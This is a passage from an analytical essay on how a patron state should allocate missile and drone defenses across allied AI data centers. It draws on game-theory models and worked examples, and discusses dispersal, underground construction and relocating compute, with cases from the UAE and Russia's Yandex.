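One of their results is that a site can be too secure. Suppose only A and C exist, k is low, and the patron thinks it is equally likely to face either of two adversaries. One values A at 10 and C at 5, as the patron does. The other values A at 8 and C at 10, perhaps because C is in a capital city. Without shields, each site is hit half the time and the patron's expected loss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

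Suppose someone offers the patron a free shield for C that cuts an attack's chance of success there to 0.3. The second adversary, which had preferred C, can now expect only 3 from C and 6.4 from A. Both adversaries therefore attack A, and the patron's expected loss rises to 8. The patron should refuse the shield or install a weaker one. A shield that cuts the chance of success at C only to 0.65 leaves C slightly more attractive than A to the second adversary, and the patron's expected loss falls to 5.6.

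Bier and her co-authors find that the patron should often leave some sites undefended, particularly when its budget is tight and the sites differ widely in value. This hurts the hosts of the undefended sites, but spreading protection evenly can leave the allies as a group worse off.

A shield may not be worth its cost when there are many similar sites. Suppose there are 60, the adversary will attack one, and the patron can't tell which. A shield costs 0.5 and saves 5 if the attack comes to its site. The chance of that is 1 in 60, so the expected saving is at most about 0.08, a sixth of the cost. *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), Bier's summary of the model, concludes that a central defender facing many indistinguishable targets should defend none of them. Separate hosts might still buy shields to push the attack onto one another, and their combined spending can grow without limit as the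 number of sites rises.

The advice changes if the adversary is more likely to attack one site than any of the others. Bier finds that when there are enough other sites, the patron should act as though that one were the only site that mattered. This can be true even if the patron would rather lose it than one of the others. Stargate UAE, which Iran has singled out, is an obvious candidate for such a site.

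Politics may stop a patron from following this advice. Bier writes that Congress guaranteed every American state 0.75% of certain counterterrorism grants, regardless of the state's risk. A separate program for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Officials from small states argued that their citizens had a right to the same protection as everyone else. Allied governments can make the same argument to Washington and can also threaten to cancel a base agreement.

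Bier therefore recommends raising the attacker's costs when there are too many targets to harden. Higher costs also make interceptors more useful. The split budget saves 3.1 if k is below 4.9, but the full 8 if k is between 4.9 and 8.

### Should the patron hide its defenses?

Bier and her co-authors find that a defender does better by announcing its defenses than by keeping them secret. A defender who announces can always choose the same allocation it would have chosen in secret, so announcing can't leave it worse off, and doing so may lead the attacker to pick a less damaging target or give up.

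When k was 3 in the earlier example, a secret shield at A saved more than a visible one because the attacker had no idea that the shield existed. In the model of Bier and her co-authors, by contrast, an attacker who can't see the defenses still works out where a sensible defender would have put them. A patron might benefit from complete surprise once, but it can't plan on surprising the same adversary every time.

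The advice to announce also depends on the patron being able to divide its defenses finely. Suppose the 0.5 comes as a single battery, which has to go to either A or B. If the patron openly puts it at A, the attacker hits B for 6.4. If the patron instead chooses secretly at random, with a 62% chance of A and a 38% chance of B, the attacker expects 8 − 0.62 × 5 = 4.9 from A and the same from B. Hiding the location of one battery therefore works as well as splitting it between the sites. The patron can publish the odds as long as it conceals the result, and with k = 5 those odds would deter the attack.

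Bier makes the same point about air marshals. A marshal can't be split between flights, so keeping secret which flights have one makes a small number of marshals more useful. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for the best odds of shielding each site, for any number of sites and shields, when the attacker responds to those odds.

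American agencies already randomize how they deploy security. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) lists four systems based on game theory. ARMOR randomized checkpoints and patrol routes at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS scheduled air marshals. GUARDS helped allocate security staff across more than 400 airports, and PROTECT generated random patrols for the Coast Guard.

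A missile battery is harder to move at random than a patrol boat. Moving it to another country takes heavy transport and the host's permission, and reconnaissance satellites may find it before the next move. The attacker can also wait for a fresh satellite image before entering the drones' coordinates. Random placement is more promising for jammers, portable interceptors and inspection teams, which can move within a day and fit inside a building.

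Secrecy can also help a defender protect a weak site without revealing the weakness. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) considers a defender who knows that one site is weaker than it looks. Extra protection makes the site safer but may also alert the attacker to the weakness. If jammers suddenly appeared at only one hub, for example, an adversary might suspect that it was vulnerable. Regularly deploying defenses at randomly chosen sites would make the added protection less conspicuous.

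Attackers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues use a "quantal response" model, in which an attacker usually but not always picks better targets over worse ones. In the split-budget example, C offers the attacker 4 and the defended sites offer 4.9, so an attacker that misjudges slightly could easily hit C. A patron should therefore expect some attacks on the sites it rightly left undefended.

### Attacks on several sites at once

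An adversary with hundreds of drones can attack more than one target. Game theorists study this problem with Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and the larger force wins each battlefield. A variant called General Lotto lets each side's total vary, as long as it stays within budget on average.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, start from a known result for a defender who succeeds only by holding every site. Let n be the number of sites, Y the attacker's total force and X the defender's. The defender's chance of holding them all depends on one ratio:

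α = nY ÷ X

If α is 1 or less, the chance is 1 − α/2. If α is above 1, the chance is 1/(2α).

A patron with five times the adversary's force has a 70% chance of holding three sites, a 50% chance of holding five, and a 25% chance of holding ten. For a 90% chance of holding n sites, it needs 5n times the adversary's force, or fifty times as much for ten sites. It needs this much because the adversary can put its whole force into one site, chosen at random, while the patron has to defend all of them.

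Holding every site is a harsh standard, but it makes sense when the adversary wants to show that the patron can't protect its allies, since a single burning data center would show that. A patron that cares about lost computing can accept some losses. In one of Xu and Lui's models of simultaneous attacks, the attacker goes after at least as many targets as the defender protects. Some undefended sites may therefore be hit even when the patron has done the best it can. Bier suggests that occasional small attacks could even be a sign that a defense is working.

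### Making every missile a bad bargain

Prim-Read allocation, a method from missile defense planning, extends Powell's rule to attacks of unknown size. The defender sets a ceiling on the expected damage from each attacking missile, then finds the smallest number of interceptors that keeps every site under that ceiling. In *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems*, Burr and Falk show that a simple step-by-step procedure finds the best whole-number allocation.

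Suppose missiles arrive one at a time, each interceptor has an even chance of stopping one, and any missile that gets through destroys the site. The patron sets the ceiling at an average expected loss of 2 per missile. At A, which is worth 10, it must fire three interceptors at the first missile, because two would leave an expected loss of 2.5. It fires two at the second missile, two at the third and one at the fourth. It fires none at the fifth, because the attacker will then have used five missiles on a site worth 10, which is 2 per missile. A therefore needs eight interceptors, and the same calculation gives five for B and three for C.

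The attacker now gets no more than 2 per missile at any site, however many it sends. If a missile is worth more than 2 to it elsewhere, perhaps against a refinery, it has no reason to fire at any of the three sites. This ceiling on the gain per missile also determines how many sites to defend, because a site worth less than the ceiling needs no interceptors. With a ceiling of 6, A and B need one interceptor each and C needs none. But lowering the ceiling from 2 to 1 raises the number of interceptors needed at A alone from 8 to 23.

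In preferential defense, the defender gives up some sites to save others and relies on the attacker not knowing which. *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, a technical report, considers identical targets and an attacker who knows how many interceptors there are but not where they are.

In a hypothetical case, a patron has nine equal sites and nine interceptors that never miss, and an adversary has 18 missiles. Each interceptor can protect only the site where it stands. If the patron gives every site one interceptor, the adversary sends two missiles to each and destroys all nine.

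The patron could instead randomly assign two interceptors to three sites, one to another three, and none to the last three. A single missile then has a one-in-three chance of destroying the site it is aimed at, two missiles have a two-in-three chance, and three are certain to succeed. Each missile destroys a third of a site on average, so the 18 destroy six, however the adversary spreads them, and three survive. Those three survive only because the layout is secret. An adversary that learned it could send one, two or three missiles to each site as needed and destroy all nine again.

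The technical report looks for strategies that perform well over a wide range of attack sizes, even if they aren't the best for any one size. The nine-site plan is one such strategy because each missile does the same expected damage whether the adversary sends 3 or 27.

Planners developed these ideas for targets such as missile silos, which all belong to one government. Here, each of the nine hosts would want to know whether its site was one of the three without defenses, and any of them might leak the answer or refuse to take part. The patron could put launchers at all nine sites and vary only the number of missiles inside, which a satellite photograph wouldn't show. This would satisfy the hosts only as long as none of them looked inside the launchers. *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems* argues that moving the defenses and disguising the targets reinforce each other, but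 a gigawatt data center is difficult to disguise.

### What would it take to defend every major site?

The calculations so far assume the patron can buy protection in any quantity. In practice, it buys batteries that each cover a limited area. As Brown and colleagues explain, an interceptor has a limited range and can hit a missile only during certain parts of its flight, so a battery at A usually does not protect B.

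The estimate below covers ballistic missiles and rests on these assumptions:

- There are 60 sites to defend. The Oxford count of cloud hubs implies at least 61 American-run hubs with AI chips outside the United States, though not all of the hosts are allies.
- Each hub needs between one and three batteries. Amazon's availability zones can be up to 100 km apart, which may be too far for one battery to cover.
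- Each battery has to stop 20 missiles, with two interceptors for each.
- A battery costs $500 million without interceptors, an interceptor costs $4 million, and factories make 600 interceptors a year. These are round planning numbers for a Patriot-type system, not contract prices.

| | Five sites, one battery each | 60 hubs, one battery each | 60 hubs, three batteries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 5 | 60 | 180 |
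| Interceptors | 200 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| Total cost | $3.3 billion | $40 billion | $119 billion |
| Years of interceptor production | 0.3 | 4 | 12 |

Crews, maintenance and replacement interceptors would add to these totals. The production figures also assume that nobody else buys any interceptors.

Even this would provide only moderate protection. If each interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time and the two fail independently, 4% of missiles get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is 44%. *Simple Model for BMD*, a paper on sizing missile defenses, discusses a stricter standard of at most an even chance that one warhead gets through when the enemy fires its whole arsenal, which the paper puts at 50 to 200 missiles, at a single city. The two interceptors also may not fail independently. Washburn (2000) explains in *Notes on Firing Theory* that shots often share an error, such as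 a wrong estimate of the target's location, so a second shot helps less than the simple calculation suggests.

Twenty missiles is also a small attack by the standards of 2026. The UAE faced 137 on the first day of the war with Iran. To prepare each of 60 hubs for an attack of that size, the patron would need 16,440 interceptors, or 27 years of production. The adversary would need only 137 missiles, because it can choose their target too late for the patron to move its interceptors.

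A long war would also use up the stock of interceptors. Iran fired roughly 550 missiles at the UAE up to April 7. At two interceptors per missile, the UAE alone would have used about 1,100 in less than six weeks, which is nearly two years of the assumed production.

Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest sites. On these assumptions, a battery with 40 interceptors costs $660 million, less than 2% of the cost of a gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's model. But the same battery costs more than a data center smaller than about 17 MW. Backing up a small hub's work elsewhere, or moving that work to a defended place, would make more sense than buying the hub its own missile defense.

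### Cities and bases come first

A patron may also need the same interceptors to defend other targets. Suppose the three-site example includes an air base that both sides value at 20, so an attack on it would cause an expected loss of 16 if it were undefended. The patron can again reduce the attacker's success probabilities by a total of 0.5. Powell's rule now assigns 0.43 of that reduction to the base, 0.07 to A and none to B. The base therefore receives 87% of the defense budget, and the worst expected loss is 7.3 instead of 4.9.

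A city would take even more, and no government would openly weigh its residents' lives against months of delay to a training run. In a war, the patron will probably defend its own forces and its allies' capitals first. A data center near one of them may get some protection. A patron that promises interceptors to data centers in peacetime should therefore expect adversaries to doubt that the interceptors would stay there.

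Cheaper defenses could protect more sites. Drones caused the damage to Amazon's buildings in March, and stopping a drone doesn't require a Patriot missile. If guns, jammers, nets and small interceptors cost $50 million per availability zone, the patron and its hosts could equip all 180 zones in the estimate for $9 billion, less than a tenth of what missile defenses would cost. Larger campuses would cost more to defend. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the original plan for Stargate UAE covered ten square miles, and short-range weapons at one corner could not protect the opposite one.

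The best use of a limited budget is probably drone defenses at most major sites and missile defenses at a few. If every site had drone defenses, the adversary would have no easy site to switch to and would have to use scarcer missiles or give up. If this raised k from 5 to 7 and left the chance of success unchanged, the extra protection needed to deter an attack on the three sites would fall from 0.48 to 0.10. The gain would be smaller against a country that already has thousands of missiles and few better uses for them.

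## Should compute be concentrated in defended places?

A patron that can't defend every site could reduce the number of sites. If American companies moved B's and C's computing to A, an adversary that found A well defended would have no other allied data center to attack. But A would then hold all the computing, so a successful attack on it would do far more damage.

### Three sites or one

A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 5, so merging them creates a site worth 23. If the patron spends its whole defense budget there, an attack has a 0.3 chance of success and an expected loss of 6.9. That is slightly worse than the 6.4 from keeping the sites separate and shielding only A, and much worse than the 4.9 from splitting the same budget between A and B. Merging beats shielding A alone only if an attack's chance of success at the merged site falls below about 0.28, and it beats the split only if that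 chance falls below about 0.21.

Those figures apply if an attack occurs. The next table shows how much the patron must lower an attack's chance of success, summed over all the sites it defends, for no attack to be worthwhile.

| Cost of attacking (k) | Three separate sites | One merged site |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
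| 2 | 1.55 | 0.71 |

Merging the three sites reduces the protection needed when k is below about 4.4. An adversary that risks little would attack any of the sites, so without merging, the patron would have to protect all three. An adversary with a lot to lose would not have attacked B or C anyway, and moving the work from B and C to A gives it more reason to attack A. With k = 7, the merged site needs about five times as much protection as the three separate ones.

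The table treats each 0.1 of protection as equally easy to add. If each layer of defense instead halves an attack's chance of success, each further 0.1 at the merged site takes more layers than the one before, and merging reduces the total defense needed only when k is below about 3.3.

If a rival only wants to stop one training run at A, attacking B is no substitute. Concentrating compute by moving B's work next to that run would therefore endanger the work with no benefit.

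So far, a successful attack has destroyed the whole site, which a few drones could hardly do to a campus several kilometers across. If it destroys only a share f of the merged site, the expected loss is

0.3 × f × 23 = 6.9f

This is less than the split's 4.9 as long as f is below about 0.71. If a successful attack never destroys more than 10, which is what A held before, the expected loss is 3. However, that comparison still assumes that an attack can destroy all of a separate site. If attacks destroy the same share of any site, merging is as bad as before. The case for concentration therefore depends on the damage from one attack staying about the same as the site grows.

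Even then, the adversary can attack again. Three successful attacks would destroy the merged site, and after the first one the adversary would know exactly where to aim.

### Larger convoys, fewer losses

Britain faced a similar choice in the Second World War, when it had to decide how many merchant ships should cross the Atlantic together. Escorts and aircraft both reduced losses to U-boats, and about eight hours of air cover a day cut losses by a third, according to *May 1943* (Utopia, You Are Standing In It, 2020). But after the heavy sinkings of autumn 1942, the navy couldn't count on getting enough aircraft quickly, so its researchers, under the physicist Patrick Blackett, looked for something it could change at once and examined convoy size.

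The navy's researchers found that an attack sank about the same number of ships whether the convoy was large or small. A U-boat that got past the escorts always had more targets than it could sink, as Weapons and Warfare explains. Large convoys were also only slightly easier to spot, according to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*. Suppose U-boats find a third of all convoys and sink four ships in each attack. If 240 ships cross in six convoys of 40, U-boats attack two convoys and sink eight ships. If the same ships cross in three convoys of 80, U-boats attack one convoy and sink four. The navy changed its orders in spring 1943, after weeks of argument, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing.

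Blackett worked from statistics, and another analyst later gave the geometrical reason, according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League. Merchant ships fill a convoy's area while escorts line its perimeter, and as a convoy gets larger, its perimeter grows more slowly than its area.

The same is true of land. The original plan for the UAE's AI campus covered 26 square kilometers. A single square of that area has a perimeter of about 20 km, while nine equal squares with the same total area have a combined perimeter of 61 km. Fences, patrol roads and guards would therefore cost roughly three times as much for the nine sites.

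Concentrating compute brings the same saving in air defense only if the weapons have enough range. A battery that covers the whole campus could protect only one of nine scattered sites, so the patron would need nine batteries to defend them instead of one. A short-range gun that covers a 1.7 km square offers no saving, because the campus contains nine such squares and the patron needs nine guns either way.

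The convoy result applies only partly to data centers. In the example with 240 ships, the whole saving came from U-boats finding fewer convoys, but an adversary with satellites already knows where the large data centers are and is limited by its weapons instead. If each missile that gets through destroys one building, merging sites saves buildings only if it helps the defenders stop more missiles. Buildings on a campus may also share a substation, so one hit could shut down several, whereas ships sink one at a time. British researchers also considered that U-boats might learn to fire salvos from a distance into large, dense convoys, which would have made larger convoys more vulnerable.

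### Spreading out in the UAE

The UAE's plans have moved away from concentration since Iran's attacks. Four of the six people Reuters interviewed for a September report said the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster, is expected to stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42, the company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

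Soliman also recommends against putting gigawatts of capacity in "a single target-rich cluster". But he notes that defending a whole country is typically harder than defending a few points within it, and a network spread across the UAE has more points to defend. At the earlier planning figure of $660 million for a battery with 40 interceptors, protecting nine sites instead of one would add $5.3 billion, less than 3% of the roughly $190 billion that 5 GW of data centers would cost in Epoch AI's model. Obtaining the 320 additional interceptors would be harder than paying for them, because they amount to more than half a year of the assumed production.

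Dispersal can also make defenses unnecessary. Suppose the 23 is divided evenly among seven sites with no shields. An attack on any one site would do an expected 2.6 in damage, which isn't worthwhile if k is 3.

This works only if the adversary loses the full 3 for every site it strikes. Each strike uses up weapons, but the adversary may suffer retaliation only once, however many sites it hits. If weapons account for 1 of the 3 and retaliation for 2, the adversary loses 9 by attacking all seven sites and does an expected 18.4 in damage, so it attacks them all. Dispersal therefore protects better against an adversary that is short of missiles than against one that mainly fears retaliation.

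Spreading sites within one country also keeps the losses from displacement inside that country. If interceptors near Abu Dhabi divert an attack to a site in Fujairah, the government that placed them bears the loss, so it had a strong reason to consider both sites when deciding where to put them.

### Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex may not have needed to keep two of its three supercomputers together at Sasovo. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source saying that all three work independently and can run in different places. If so, the company accepted the risk of a shared site without getting a larger training cluster.

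Smoke could have made a small fire much more destructive. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) said that the sites cool their equipment with outside air, so fans could have drawn soot through the filters and onto circuit boards, where carbon particles cause short circuits. They were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Yandex later said that all three supercomputers had survived and that it had moved them to new sites. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the machines could hardly have been total losses if it is now installing them elsewhere. By the specialists' reasoning, shared air or power at the merged site at A can raise f well above the share of buildings that drones hit.

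The company's other services fared better because it had several sites. A source familiar with its systems told The Bell that Yandex can lose one data center without critical consequences, but losing two causes serious problems and losing three could threaten core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's data centers. By November 10, Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and had permanently lost the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity.

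Russia may be the closest existing case of computing concentrated under strong air defenses. A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and the surrounding region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. If that estimate excludes neighboring regions such as Kaluga and Vladimir, the known October strikes all hit data centers in the other 20%. That is what one would expect if Moscow's defenses protect the sites inside them. But the strikes also hit some of Russia's largest data centers, which Ukraine might have chosen regardless of Moscow's defenses. In addition, Yandex's two large sites near Moscow are in towns that regularly face drone attacks.

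### Building underground

An owner can keep a site in one place and still limit what an attack destroys by putting it underground. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country is moving digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal. Russia's new guidance recommends underground construction for strategic sites, and the governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has suggested using worked-out open-pit mines. Emirati officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The mountains are in the north and northeast, the part of the country closest to Iran.

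Jones reports an estimate by the bunker developer Larry Hall that a hardened underground building in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. A shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. But the building is a small part of an AI data center's cost. In Epoch AI's model, servers and networks make up about two thirds of the total. Even if going underground doubled the cost of everything else, the total would rise by about a third, to $50 billion per gigawatt.

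The delay may matter more than the cost, since Hall estimates that an underground site can take twice as long to build as an ordinary one. Until it opens, the computing has to run above ground or wait. Underground sites are also harder to maintain and expand, a drawback for owners who replace their chips every few years.

Rock also can't protect everything, because at least part of the cooling system has to stay outside to release the chips' heat, and the power lines are outside too. An attack on this equipment could still stop the data center, but the operator could resume work after replacing some chillers or transformers instead of tens of thousands of chips. In the model, going underground mainly reduces the damage from a successful attack and may do less to reduce the chance of one.

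Jamming, camouflage and other measures for existing sites are cheaper. People in the Russian industry expect protection to raise providers' prices by about 10%, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks*.

### What dispersal costs AI work

Each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. This matters in the UAE, where the first gigawatt alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do now. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, near the original campus, to supply data centers. If the computing goes elsewhere, the UAE will have to build more transmission lines or plants.

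Those lines also need protection. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that security has to extend to substations, cable routes and subsea links. Spreading out the data halls achieves little if they all depend on one power plant that an adversary can hit instead.

For training, the harder problem is communication between sites. The National reports that large training runs work best when the chips are close together and that splitting a cluster can reduce performance. Distance is a small part of this, since light in a fiber makes the round trip between two sites 200 km apart in about two milliseconds. The amount of data is the larger obstacle, because in ordinary training every group of chips shares its corrections to the model after each step.

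Suppose two sites jointly train a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, and the correction to each number takes two bytes. After every step, each site must send the other 16 terabits, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If a step takes 10 seconds and the chips have to wait for the exchange, training takes 16% longer. The developer could let the sites work separately for 50 steps between exchanges, which would cut the delay to about 0.3%. But the two copies of the model would diverge in the meantime, and combining them may undo some of what each has learned.

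With these numbers, dispersal slows training but doesn't make it impossible, and the size of the slowdown depends heavily on the network link and the training method. If developers start training across sites around late 2027, as Epoch AI guessed, the main technical argument for giant campuses will weaken.

If a run spread over nine sites needs all nine, an adversary can stop it by hitting the worst defended one, so the patron has to protect every site. Dispersal makes the run safer only if the software can carry on with eight sites, in which case losing one would slow the run by about a ninth instead of stopping it.

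Spare capacity is the only thing that dispersal makes cheaper. An owner with a single campus has to build a second one to be sure of replacing it. An owner with nine equal sites can run each at eight ninths of its capacity, so that if one is lost, the other eight can take over its work. This takes only 12.5% more capacity than the owner uses. For 5 GW of work, the extra capacity costs about $24 billion in Epoch AI's model, compared with $190 billion for a duplicate campus. The spare chips can do less urgent work until they're needed.

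Russia had little spare computing capacity in October. Customers already occupied nearly 90% of its cloud capacity, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*. Moscow had about 50 MW of unused data center capacity, according to TechRadar, less than the capacity of Yandex's 63 MW site at Kaluga. In November, President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for the government, which can claim it with 24 hours' notice, though owners can keep using it until the government does.

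Data and models are far easier to protect than chips. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies in different regions. The trillion-number model in the example above takes about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive, although the records needed to resume training take several times more. A developer that stores copies far away can still lose months to an attack, but it doesn't have to retrain the model from scratch.

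### Moving compute to a safer country

Companies can concentrate computing in one country without putting it all in one building. Suppose American companies move the work at A, B and C to the United States but keep it in three separate places, without any shields. With k = 3, the best target scores 5, so an adversary attacks none of them if it thinks striking American soil adds more than 5 to its expected losses. If the companies put everything in one building instead, the added loss has to exceed 15.4 to deter an attack. The patron's power to retaliate is therefore more useful when the computing is at home and spread out.

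Ukraine has already relied on this. According to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by Lehdonvirta's research group, the Ukrainian government moved core systems to American cloud companies in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. *Data centre warfare* concludes that Russia is now more exposed than Ukraine, because sanctions and laws on where companies may store personal data have kept Russia's important computing inside the country.

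Russia has begun to loosen those limits. The Free Press Journal, citing the Russian news outlet RBC, reported that businesses were discussing with the government whether to build data centers in countries that Moscow considers "friendly". Hale (2026), in *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*, reported in early November that Putin had opened the way for companies to do so. Officials have also considered AI sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, where companies have been looking for backup capacity. TechRadar quotes Alexey Borshchov, who works on AI projects at Avandok, as saying the aim is to have backup sites rather than to move the main infrastructure.

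A country such as Kazakhstan would be relying on Ukraine's restraint if it hosted a Yandex server. The server should be safer there than in Kaluga, because Ukraine could probably not strike it without turning a neutral country against itself. But Kazakhstan would be taking on a risk that it doesn't have now, as B's host does when the patron shields A.

Moving AI computing is harder than moving a bank's records because it needs so much power. The 8 to 10 GW planned in the Gulf states is between a quarter and a half of what Epoch AI expected all American AI data centers to need by late 2027. The National reports that new AI campuses in the United States can already wait years for electricity. Yandex removed three supercomputers from its damaged sites within about three weeks, but it was still installing them at their new sites at the end of October, and they are tiny compared with a gigawatt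 campus.

Many hosts also don't want their computing to leave. Ukraine plans a data center abroad with embassy-like status, similar to the one Estonia uses in Luxembourg. But deputy digital minister Vitaliy Balashov insists that a copy of state data must stay in Ukraine, and classified information can't leave at all, according to UA.News' *Ukraine plans to establish a data center abroad to protect government data*. The government is also looking for investors in a large AI data center in Ukraine, which the digital minister calls an important part of sovereignty, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine seeks investment partners for AI data center*. Ukraine is under regular bombardment, so the government evidently considers a domestic data center worth the danger.

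Gulf governments are paying for much of the data center construction in their countries and want an industry to replace oil. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips. If Washington now asked the UAE to leave those chips in the United States, it would have less reason to keep those commitments.

Soliman argues that threats tend to strengthen a government's commitment to a strategic industry, and cites Taiwan's chip factories, which grew under decades of Chinese pressure. But the world now depends on these factories, and a war could destroy them. Taiwan's importance may still explain why an exposed host might prefer a large data center to a small one. A patron has more reason to defend a country whose loss would do it serious harm.

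A patron could meet some of these wishes by dividing the work. Hosts could run trained models at home, since this work can be dispersed with little loss and local users benefit from short distances, while the largest training runs stay on the patron's soil. The computing that an adversary is most likely to single out would then also be where an attack is riskiest for the attacker. The UAE would probably object, since a 5 GW campus is far more than it needs to serve its own population.
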